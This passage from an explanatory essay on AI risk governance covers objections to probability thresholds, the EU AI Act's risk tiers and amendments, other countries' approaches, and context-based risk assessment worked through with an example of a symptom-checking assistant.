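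Practice has been slower to change. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave out the safety margin and apply their thresholds in different ways, which makes them hard for outsiders to compare. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) noted that nobody had published a single authoritative and generally accepted set of thresholds, although governments had set this as a goal in Seoul. Campaigners have gathered signatures from around the world for the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks for clear limits on universally unacceptable risks.

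### The objection from rights

Some critics would reject all four decision rules for certain uses of AI. They hold that rights protect people from others who would gain by violating them, so even a large benefit doesn't by itself justify violating one. Suppose an employer uses software to read its employees' emotions. Critics object mainly to the practice itself, which they think wrongs employees even when the software works as intended. A more accurate version might be even more intrusive. On this view, the probability of the wrong is already 100%, and better engineering can't reduce it.

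Putting a number on the severity doesn't help much either. Caputo and colleagues think that damage to fundamental rights may be inherently qualitative. A figure for the loss of privacy could also encourage the employer to weigh it against a gain in productivity. The critics reject that trade-off and conclude that the law should ban such uses whatever their benefits.

Defenders of risk-based rules can reply that such rules often include bans. The EU's AI Act, as Fry notes, prohibits some practices outright and sorts the rest by risk. Older industries have absolute requirements too. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. One common safety goal is that no single failure should cause a death, however rare that failure is.

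This reply works, but it means accepting that a risk assessment can't produce the list of bans, so lawmakers need other grounds for deciding what to ban. They may also consider benefits again when they write exceptions. The AI Act, for example, allows employers to infer emotions for medical or safety reasons.

The objection is also much weaker for systems that harm people by mistake. Software that assesses benefit claims may violate the rights of someone it wrongly refuses, but human officials sometimes do the same. A ban on every process that might violate someone's rights would therefore leave nobody to handle claims. Whether these uses are acceptable depends on how often mistakes happen, how serious they are and whether people can get them corrected, so a risk assessment is still necessary.

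Bans on uses are easier to enforce than bans on outcomes. An inspector can check whether a company sells emotion-reading software to employers. It is much harder to establish that a model will never help anyone make a weapon, because even its developers don't fully understand how it works. Touzet and colleagues want more research on AI systems that developers can prove are safe, partly to make firm guarantees of this kind possible.

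### The objection from unknown probabilities

Fry draws on the legal scholar Julia Black to distinguish risk from deep uncertainty. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes in which AI escaped human control. Calling this danger a "risk" suggests that somebody can calculate it, and a figure such as 1 in 100,000 makes a guess look like a measurement.

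The objection applies to some dangers more than others. Organisations already keep records of cyberattacks. Caputo and colleagues also expect AI to cause minor attacks before major ones, and the minor ones would provide data for better estimates. A catastrophic loss of control may come without such warning.

Assessors can respond by describing scenarios. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a criminal gang that uses AI to collect email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages, then demands money from small businesses. An assessor can test how much a model helps with each step without knowing how many gangs will try. Where numbers are unavailable, Caputo and colleagues suggest assigning the highest tier to a scenario that has fully occurred and lower tiers to partial signs of it. However, assessors who rely on scenarios will overlook dangers nobody has imagined.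 Touzet and colleagues also point out that scenarios without estimates are not enough to decide how much to spend on prevention.

A second response is to give a range. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends Bayesian networks, models that link the probabilities of several events and revise them as evidence arrives. But a range that reflects the real uncertainty may be too wide to settle the decision. If experts put the chance of a disaster between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, and the limit is 1 in 100,000, the risk could be anywhere from a tenth of the limit to 100 times the limit. Somebody has to decide which end of the range to compare with the limit, and that choice could affect the decision more than anything in the model.

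The remaining option is precaution, which means treating an unknown danger as serious until evidence shows otherwise. The Department of Defense does something like this for software, because it considers the probability of a software failure "difficult at best" to determine. It bases the amount of analysis and testing on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. If a team skips the work required for the most critical software, it must record the risk as High, so the missing evidence counts against the system.

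Precaution can delay or block useful systems whose dangers turn out to be small. While the health service waited for firmer evidence about its classifier, the GPs would keep missing 30 cancers a year. Such a delay, like a long consultation, is easier to justify when the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse.

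## How laws sort AI into risk tiers

Many lawmakers sort AI into classes and attach a set of duties to each class, because they have to write rules for systems they have never seen, in settings they know little about. By contrast, a health service knows its own patients, so it can weigh missed cancers against longer waits for patients.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most detailed example. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (8 July 2026) amended it and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the amended text.

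The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary, describes four levels of risk:

| Tier | What puts a system there | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | One of nine banned practices | Nobody may sell or use it for that practice |
| High | A safety role in a regulated product, or a use on the Act's list | Risk management, testing, documentation and human oversight |
| Limited | Talking to people, generating content or reading emotions, for example | People must be able to find out that AI is involved |
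| Minimal | Everything else | Almost no duties |

The tiers can overlap. A high-risk system that talks to people has the transparency duties as well.

### Banned practices

Some bans depend on the setting. An employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may use the same software on its customers, but the software is then high-risk and the shop must tell them about it. The Act also bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. If the police combine profiling with other evidence, the system is high-risk instead.

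The newest ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Because the model itself can't check for consent, the amended Act divides the responsibility between providers and deployers:

- A provider breaks the ban if it designs a system for this purpose. It also does so if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from the system and the provider has no reasonable safeguards.
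- A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the system in order to make such material.

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting privately, so someone who makes such an image at home falls under criminal law instead.

### Two routes to high risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, such as a lift or a medical device, or is such a product itself. This applies only if an outside body must assess the product before sale because of risks to health or safety.

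AI that detects a person between a lift's doors is a safety component. The 2026 amendment excludes software for convenience and efficiency, so AI that only shortens waiting times normally doesn't count as one. But the exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger people, so a provider has to consider the effects of failure as well as the software's purpose.

Cars and aircraft stay mostly under their own safety laws, as does machinery since the amendment. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

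The other route is a list of uses, which falls into eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The tier depends on what the software does as well as the area it is used in. For example, software that scores people's creditworthiness is on the list, but software that detects financial fraud is not.

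#### The exemption

A listed use can escape the high tier if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions. The examples from a school are illustrative:

| Condition | Possible example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting exam scripts by subject |
| It improves work that a person has already finished | Tidying the wording of a teacher's comments |
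| It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them, unless a person properly reviews the change | Pointing out that one teacher has started to mark more harshly |
| It prepares for an assessment | Converting handwriting to text before a teacher marks it |

The provider decides whether the exemption applies. Before selling the system, it has to write down its reasons and enter the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasons.

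The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically process personal data to evaluate someone. A city that built a system like Amsterdam's Smart Check today therefore probably couldn't claim the exemption, even if it argued that the system only did preparatory work for an officer's decision.

#### Where the list considers context

Lawmakers or the Commission make much of the contextual judgement when they decide which uses to list. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas if they are at least as risky as those already listed. It must consider how far people depend on the outcome, whether they can opt out, how much power the deployer has over them and how easy the result is to reverse. These factors resemble Hansson's questions about who decides and who is exposed. However, the Commission assesses a whole category of use, and a particular employer's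 or school's use may be more or less risky than the category as a whole.

### One model in three uses

Suppose three companies build products on the same general-purpose model. One product drafts emails, one ranks job applicants and one scores school exams. Each company is the provider of its own product.

| | Drafting emails | Ranking applicants | Scoring exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | Limited or minimal | High | High |
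| Reason | Not a listed use | Listed under employment | Listed under education |
| Provider's main duties | Mark generated text so that software can detect it | Manage risks, test, document, design for human oversight, register | The same as for ranking applicants |
| Deployer's main duties | Support staff in learning about AI | Assign competent overseers, monitor, keep logs for at least six months | The same, plus a rights assessment in a state school |
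| Whom the deployer must tell | Usually nobody | Applicants | Pupils |
| Main duties apply from | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

Even the email product's provider has some duties. If the model writes a whole message, the provider must mark the text as artificial in a way that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. This does not apply if the model only corrects the user's draft.

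The company that makes the applicant-ranking system must use data that reflects the places and people the system is for, so a system trained only on American CVs might not suit Portuguese employers. The company also has to test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, which makes it harder to adjust the standard after seeing the results.

The Act requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not define an acceptable level. The company makes this judgement, and for most listed uses no outside body checks it before the product goes on sale, though biometric systems sometimes need an outside check. Applicants must be told that AI is involved, but they have no say in how many qualified people the system may wrongly rank at the bottom.

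### When a deployer takes on a provider's duties

An employer that buys the ranking product is normally just its deployer. Article 25 of the Act makes a deployer, or anybody else in the supply chain, the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently
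- substantially modifies such a system, and the system is still high-risk afterwards
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The last of these could apply to an employer that bought the email product. If the employer connects the product to its recruitment inbox and instructs it to rank every CV, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then has to manage the risks, write technical documentation and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, which few employers could do for a model somebody else trained.

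The original provider must normally give the employer documentation and technical access and explain known weaknesses. It doesn't have to do this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The employer would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out. This exemption should discourage repurposing, which may be what lawmakers wanted, but it does less to protect people who apply to an employer that repurposes the product anyway.

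But if the email company's own sales material does not consistently exclude hiring, its product could be high-risk from the start under the European Commission's draft guidelines. The email company would have the provider's duties, and the employer would still be a deployer.

It is unclear whether a recruiter who pastes two CVs into a chatbot just once changes the product's intended purpose or only misuses the product. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines that explain in more detail when Article 25 applies.

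### Who must assess effects on rights

Some deployers of listed high-risk systems must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone using AI to score people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt.

The deployer must describe how, when and how often it will use the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The assessment must cover the categories of people likely to be affected "in the specific context", whether or not they use the system. For exam scoring, these would include the pupils, and probably groups such as pupils with dyslexia or those writing in a second language. The deployer must then identify the specific harms each group could suffer and send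 the results to the authority that supervises the market.

This is the part of the Act that comes closest to assessing a deployment in its setting. But it leaves out many people:

- A city that ranks job applicants with AI must carry out the assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same product normally need not, even if it has far more applicants.
- A hospital whose sepsis model is high-risk only because it is a medical device need not do so either, because the duty covers only the list of uses.

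The article doesn't require deployers to consult affected people. A school could name pupils with dyslexia as a group at risk without speaking to any of them. In similar cases, a deployer may also rely on an earlier assessment, such as the provider's. This saves work, but the earlier assessment could miss local differences like those in the sepsis trials. The deployer must update the assessment if it thinks something has changed.

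### Models ruled by capability

The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose model underneath all three products. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The model's developer has to document how it trained and tested the model, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. It also has to tell companies that build on the model what the model can and can't do. The exam-scoring company needs that information for its own risk assessment.

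The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties are the same whether customers use the model for emails or exams.

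The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to check but is only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce the same ability with less computing. The Act allows for this by letting a developer argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk or change the threshold itself.

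Context still plays a small part. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions a model's reach, so how widely people use the model matters as well as what it can do.

### The delay and the missing standards

The amendment was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, just before the original date for most high-risk rules. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
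| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Missing technical standards were a major reason for the delay. For instance, the Act requires data that is "sufficiently representative" but doesn't specify how to measure that. Standards are supposed to turn such phrases into procedures and tests. A company that follows an officially recognised standard also gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement.

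The standards fell behind schedule, according to European Parliament Research. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

A company could legally comply without standards, but it would have to work out its own tests and hope the authorities accepted them. The European Parliament and Council also blame late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk were due in February 2026, but it published only a draft in May. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the remaining standards are late again, unless lawmakers change the dates.

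The delay will affect some systems long after the new dates. The rules for high-risk systems apply to products already on the market when they take effect only if the design later changes significantly. If a company sells its first copy of an applicant-ranking product in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

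This exception depends on the design, so a change of setting would not by itself bring an old product under the new rules.

### How well the tiers work

Risk tiers are only useful if people can tell which tier a system belongs to. In a 2023 study, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 business systems under drafts of the Act. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

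In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) had computer scientists and lawyers classify AI products and projects from a German database. They concluded that the Act's first draft would regulate only about 30% of these products and projects, and that it was often unclear whether a provision applied.

Neither sample was representative, and both studies tested drafts that lawmakers later changed. They also measured doubt about how to classify systems more than consistency, which can only be measured by having several assessors classify the same systems separately. But doubt remains under the final text, and the Commission's draft guidelines on the high-risk tier alone run to 451 numbered paragraphs.

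#### Classifying one's own system

When a law's scope is unclear, companies may also interpret it in their own favour. A New York City law requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools that largely replace or strongly influence human judgement. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others probably had no such tool. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is exempt or evading the law.

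The AI Act's exemption gives providers a similar choice but has stronger safeguards. A provider has to register the exempt system and keep written reasons for the exemption, and can't exempt any system that profiles people. How well these safeguards work will depend on whether authorities read the reasons.

#### The case for a fixed list

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the July changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave Brussels more time.

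Raposo is largely right about the listed uses. A company that ranks applicants will have most of the duties in December 2027 that it would have had in August 2026. But "cosmetic" is too strong for the amendment as a whole, which moved machinery to a different set of rules, narrowed the definition of a safety component and added a ban.

The main argument for a fixed list is certainty. An inspector only has to establish that a product ranks job applicants, not estimate how many people it harms, and a company can find out early in a project whether it must budget for testing. If each company could argue from its own risk estimate, companies with better lawyers might end up with fewer duties.

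A list can also predictably include systems that do little harm, such as a ranking tool at a small firm that interviews everyone who applies, and miss harmful ones. The assistant at the University of Maryland may have lowered students' grades, but it would probably not count as evaluating their learning because it mostly gave them direct answers. A list would probably also miss a general chatbot whose provider consistently excludes medical use but whose users ask about their symptoms anyway.

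Raposo's complaint about excessive demands therefore supports adjusting the duties, or widening the exemption for small deployments, more than it supports abandoning the list. Neither change would address the harmful uses that the list leaves out. To find those uses, authorities need incident reports and complaints from people AI systems have harmed.

### Other designs

South Korea, the United Kingdom and several American states have chosen different ways to decide which AI needs rules. Of the three products, none of these approaches applies much to the one that drafts emails, but they treat the other two quite differently.

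| | What triggers duties | Ranking applicants | Scoring exams | Position of affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A listed use or a regulated product | High-risk | High-risk at every level of education | Must be told; some deployers must assess their rights |
| South Korea | A listed area and a significant possible effect | High-impact | High-impact in schools but not in universities | Can ask for an explanation |
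| United Kingdom | Existing law in each sector | Equality and data protection law | Rules of the exams regulator | Depends on the sector |
| California, New York and Illinois, in their frontier AI laws | A large developer with a very capable model | No specific duties | No specific duties | Protected from catastrophes only |

#### High-impact AI in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It classes a system as "high-impact" if it is used in a listed area and could significantly affect someone's life, safety or basic rights. A company that is unsure whether its system qualifies can ask the science ministry, which addresses the kind of uncertainty that appliedAI found in Europe.

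South Korea's law defines affected people separately from users and provides for them to receive a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, where technically and reasonably possible. The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. But South Korean companies only have to make an effort to assess effects on basic rights, and the government announced it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

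#### Existing regulators in the United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI statute. The government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, asks existing regulators to apply five common principles, including fairness and safety. It rejects risk levels for whole sectors because using AI to look for superficial scratches on machinery, for instance, can be low-risk even in critical infrastructure.

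This design can account for context best because each regulator knows its own field. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, said in 2024 that using AI as the only marker of a student's work would break its rules. That is stricter than the EU's AI Act, which permits AI scoring under human oversight.

This approach is weak in fields that have no strong regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that nobody comprehensively monitors recruitment. A rejected applicant can still use equality or data protection law, but would first have to suspect that software was involved.

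#### Frontier developers in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties, publishing a safety framework and reporting serious safety incidents to the state, apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar design, and Illinois has also passed a law for large frontier developers.

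These laws concern catastrophes. California's covers dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The laws do not cover applicants whom the software wrongly rejects, however many there are, although other state or city laws may help them.

But California's law requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from using their models internally, before any customer has access. The EU's Act handles this setting less clearly, because it generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. A model like the unreleased one in the Hugging Face incident might therefore be outside the European rules when it is most dangerous.

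## How to organise risk management around contexts

Laws set duties for whole categories of AI, so an organisation that runs a particular system still has to find out what could go wrong in its own setting. It can do this in eight steps:

1. Describe the deployment, including its users, connected tools and fallbacks, and set the level of risk that the organisation will accept.
2. List the people who could suffer from the system's errors, whether or not they use it.
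3. Look for hazards together with some of those people.
4. Rate how likely and how severe each harm is.
5. Treat the risks by removing hazards or adding safeguards, then rate them again.
6. Decide whether to run the system with the risk that remains, and name the person who accepts it.
7. Monitor what happens once people use the system.
8. Reassess when the system or its setting changes.

A team will often have to return to an earlier step. For example, a patient who helps look for hazards may point out that relatives often type in the symptoms, so the team has to correct its description of the users.

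### Where official guidance puts context and consultation

The best-known guide to such a process is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for voluntary use in January 2023. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is more practical, with questions, scales and a workbook for teams that build, buy or run AI in the public sector. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a general standard on managing risk, ISO 31000. ISO and its partner body IEC adapted that standard to AI in ISO/IEC 23894, and their ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a whole organisation manages AI.

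| Guidance | Version | Place of context | Place of consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 1.0 (2023), with a draft of 2.0 open for comment | The "map" function, which usually comes before testing | Parts of "govern", "map" and "measure" |
| ISO 31000 | 2018 | Before risk assessment | Alongside every step |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Before planning, for the organisation as a whole | The organisation identifies interested parties and their requirements |
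| UK toolkit | September 2026 | Among the questions for identifying risks | End users belong to the risk team |

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" establishes the context, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the risks. To map a symptom checker, a hospital would write down its purpose, its users and what they expect of it, the relevant laws, where it will be used, the limits of its knowledge and its possible effects on patients. The hospital should then know enough for a first "go/no-go" decision. If no nurse is free to check the symptom checker's advice, the hospital could reject the product before paying for any tests.

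NIST advises organisations to consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates more risk can justify consulting fewer people, even though the communities bear the risk. NIST also lets organisations choose the parts of its framework that suit their resources. A company can therefore truthfully tell customers that it uses the framework without consulting affected communities.

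The UK toolkit puts end users on the risk team, which gives them more influence than a survey would. But it describes end users as people who use AI products, so a city that uses AI to screen benefit claims could include its own officers on the team but no claimants. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, a shorter version from the government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), partly makes up for this by requiring teams to say who the output affects and how.

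The toolkit also defines a risk as an event that affects the organisation's objectives. The impact scale in CDDO's version measures harm to the public in hours of delay, extra complaints and cost. It has no level for injury or death, so a health service would have to add one.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft of version 2.0 of its framework. The draft keeps the four functions but renames the framework the SI Risk Management Framework. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", though American agencies now use the term for everyday AI too. The bank regulator OCC (2026), for instance, applies it to fraud detection and customer service.

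NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. That wording may be removed. According to an online note to the framework, the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Whether or not the wording stays, a team made up entirely of fluent English speakers will probably overlook what happens to patients who aren't fluent.

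### Finding hazards

Khlaaf proposes a hazard log in which every entry has a field for each of the five categories of the operational design domain. The table shows one of Khlaaf's entries, about a self-driving car, beside an illustrative entry for a symptom checker.

| Field | Self-driving car | Symptom checker |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the hazard | Implementation | Design |
| Hazard | An invalid value replaces the speed limit in the planning software | The checker advises rest before it has asked about danger signs |
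| Trigger | An imprecise calculation with no valid numerical result | A user mentions only a headache |
| Application | Transport | Health |
| Users and agents | The model's user | The patient, or a relative who types for them |
| Vector | Source code | Interface |
| Protected characteristics | None | Language, disability |
| Assets | Parts of the AI system | Money, if patients sue |
| Possible effect | Uncontrolled acceleration, injury or death | A bleed around the brain goes untreated |

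The full log also has fields for a risk rating, the recommended safeguards and the rating once those safeguards are in place. Each safeguard then becomes a safety requirement for the people who build or run the system.

The field for users and agents can reveal harm that no test of the finished product would find. Another of Khlaaf's entries concerns a worker who labels training data and has to read material promoting hate crimes against people of their own gender identity. The worker could develop a long-term mental illness even if the model works perfectly.

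#### Why hardware failure rates do not fit

Engineers have good data on how often many physical parts fail. If a valve sticks once in 100 operations, two independent valves will both stick about once in 10,000. Engineers can then work upwards from known faults to their effects on the system, which is called failure modes and effects analysis, or downwards from a hazard to the combinations of faults that could cause it, which McDermid and colleagues describe as fault tree analysis.

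Khlaaf explains that software failures are systematic. They come from design flaws rather than wear, and they happen whenever the right conditions occur. A second copy of the same software adds little protection because it has the same flaws.

An AI system's error rate depends partly on where it is measured. For example, a symptom checker might always overlook heart attacks without chest pain. If these make up 2% of urgent cases at one hospital and 8% at another, this flaw will cause it to miss 2% of urgent cases at the first and 8% at the second.

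Language models complicate this because their answers also vary by chance, as when two people in the British trial received opposite advice. Giving a model the same description 100 times would show how much its advice varies for that description, but not how it would respond to one nobody has tried.

Makers of safety-critical software set a target for how often a safety function may fail when needed, then use stricter design and checking methods for stricter targets. Khlaaf argues that this approach doesn't carry over well to AI models, because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns, and many of the usual checking methods don't work on these models. The deployer therefore needs test results from cases like its own, and shouldn't assume that the error rate applies to other cases.

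#### Unsafe interactions

A system can also cause harm when every part works. System-theoretic process analysis, a method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from the losses that people want to avoid. The team draws who controls what, then asks how each instruction could be unsafe in its setting. For a symptom checker's advice to go to hospital, the four standard possibilities might look like this:

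- The checker doesn't give the advice, and someone having a stroke stays at home.
- It gives the advice needlessly, and someone with a cold drives for three hours on icy roads.
- It gives the advice too late, after 15 questions about less urgent matters.
- It withdraws the advice too soon because the user says the pain has eased.

The team then looks for the circumstances that could lead to each one. At a hospital reception desk, the checker might set the queue order while a nurse checks everyone it rates as non-urgent. Each part works as designed, but patients whose urgent condition the checker has missed are at the back of the queue, so the nurse sees them last. A list of broken parts would not include this problem, but the nurse would probably spot it at once.

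Carmakers call this kind of question the safety of the intended function. McDermid and colleagues think the industry may have overlooked it before automated driving. NIST's *Map*, part of a companion guide to the framework, likewise warns that highly accurate systems can cause harm.

System-theoretic analysis takes time, and its results depend on who takes part. A team that doesn't know how the queue works can draw a tidy diagram that misrepresents the process.

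### One symptom assistant in three settings

The following example uses invented figures. A health service buys an AI assistant that asks about symptoms and judges whether someone needs urgent care. It plans to use the assistant at a hospital's reception desk, in an app for the public and in a remote clinic. Staff at the desk enter complete symptoms, and a nurse then checks each patient and catches 80% of the urgent cases the assistant misses. Nobody checks the advice in the app or at the clinic. The clinic is hours from the nearest hospital, so the service assumes that a missed case there does ten times as much harm as one elsewhere.

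| Each month | Hospital desk | Public app | Remote clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases | 200 | 500 | 30 |
| Share the assistant misses | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Cases the assistant misses | 10 | 200 | 3 |
| Cases the check catches | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed cases that remain | 2 | 200 | 3 |
| Share of urgent cases that remain missed | 1% | 40% | 10% |
| Harm from one missed case | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Total harm | 2 | 200 | 30 |
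| Average harm per urgent patient | 0.01 | 0.4 | 1 |

The app has by far the most total harm and the highest miss rate. The clinic comes first if the service ranks the settings by the severity of a single miss or by average harm per urgent patient.

The order of the other two settings can change too. Before the nurse's check, the assistant misses more cases at the desk than at the clinic, although its miss rate at the desk is half as high. A service that ranked the settings by the number of cases the assistant misses before the check would put the clinic last.

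The result also depends on the assumption that a miss at the clinic is ten times as bad as one in the app. The clinic has the highest harm per urgent patient if a miss there is more than four times as bad, and the highest total harm only if it is more than about 67 times as bad. The service doesn't need an exact figure, since any figure between 4 and about 67 ranks the clinic highest for harm per urgent patient but not for total harm.

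Total harm is the better guide for a service that wants to prevent as much harm as possible. But the clinic has so few patients that it would almost always get lower priority by that measure, however dangerous the assistant was for each of them. Setting priorities by harm per urgent patient protects people in small settings.

#### Different safeguards

The most important safeguard at the desk is the nurses, who already catch most of the assistant's misses. If they became busier and caught only 40%, the number of uncaught cases would rise from two a month to six. The hospital should measure how many misses the nurses catch and have them see patients before the assistant's rating affects the queue.

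One treatment CDDO suggests is telling users that they are responsible for verifying the output. Its toolkit classes this as transferring the risk, which in the app would mean transferring it to people who can't tell whether a headache is dangerous. Fixed questions about danger signs, with automatic advice to call an ambulance, would be more useful because they don't depend on what the user thinks to mention. If these questions caught half of the missed cases, the app would still miss 100 a month. The service might reasonably decide not to release the app, or to limit it to booking appointments.

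The clinic has only 30 urgent cases a month, so it could arrange for a hospital doctor to review every patient by phone or video. A review that caught 80% of the misses would reduce them from three a month to about one every seven weeks. The clinic also needs a procedure for days when the connection fails, and could refer patients at a lower level of suspicion, although too low a level would send many people on long, unnecessary journeys.

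These figures don't measure how much harm the assistant causes, because some urgent cases would go unrecognised without it. If 180 of the app's 500 urgent users would have stayed at home anyway, the app adds 20 missed cases, not 200. If 250 would have stayed at home, it prevents 50. Before it decides, the service needs to estimate what people would do without the app.

#### How the wording of a risk changes its score

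The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* scores likelihood from 1 (under 5%) to 5 (over 80%). If the service records the risk as "an urgent case goes unrecognised this month", all three settings score 5, because even the desk has about an 87% chance of at least one such case. If it records the risk as "a given urgent patient goes unrecognised", the desk scores 1, the clinic 2 and the app 3. The second wording distinguishes the settings but omits how many patients each one has, so the log should also include that number.

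### What providers and deployers need to tell each other

The assistant's provider knows how it tested the product, and the health service knows how far away the nearest hospital is. Neither could have worked out the clinic's risk alone. The provider should give the deployer:

- the uses it designed and tested the product for, and those it excludes
- error rates for different kinds of case and user, with the test conditions
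- known weaknesses and earlier incidents
- its assumptions about the setting, such as a nurse who checks each patient
- advance notice of new versions

The deployer should tell the provider who uses the product and on whom, what the product can access and do, and what happens when it is wrong or unavailable. The deployer should also report errors, near misses and complaints.

Providers and hospitals both have reasons not to disclose problems. A provider may fear that a list of weaknesses will reduce its sales, while a hospital may worry about blame and patient confidentiality. CDDO suggests a process for suppliers to report known problems, along with warranties and indemnities in the contract. An indemnity may encourage a provider to be careful, but otherwise it only determines who pays after a patient is harmed.

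The official guides agree that someone has to divide this work. NIST's table matching its framework to ISO/IEC 42001 pairs the framework's items on third-party software with the standard's controls on suppliers and on allocating responsibilities. Dividing the work is harder for AI agents because cloud companies and open-source projects also supply parts of the system. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) concludes that no single party can make agents reliable and secure.

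#### When to reassess

The contract should also name the changes that require a new assessment. For the symptom assistant, they might include:

| Change | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New users | Patients at the desk enter their own symptoms | Whether they give complete information |
| New tool | The assistant can read medical records | Errors in old records, and privacy |
| New permission | The assistant can call ambulances itself | Who can stop a wrong call, and how quickly |
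| New model version | The provider replaces the model | A fixed set of test cases, including ones the old version got right |
| Weaker fallback | The hospital employs fewer night nurses | How many misses the nurses still catch |

The provider can't see a change in the deployer's night staffing, and the deployer may not notice a new model version, so each has to tell the other about such changes.

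Rerunning a small set of test cases can fail to detect a serious decline in performance. If the miss rate doubled from 5% to 10%, a test with 100 urgent cases would show about ten misses instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test is better at revealing specific changes, such as a new version that misses strokes the old one recognised.

### Testing, monitoring and safety cases

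#### Tests in the field

NIST wants organisations to show that a system performs well in conditions similar to those where it will be used. The health service could begin by running the assistant silently at the clinic, so that staff make decisions without seeing its advice. The Boston sepsis study hid its alerts in the same way. A silent run puts no patient at risk from wrong advice, but the health service can't learn from it whether staff would follow bad advice or ignore good advice.

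In the next stage, staff could see the advice while a hospital doctor reviews every patient. The service would relax the review only if the results were good. Bengio and colleagues recommend a similar gradual rollout, modelled on clinical trials, for studying the effects of AI on mental health.

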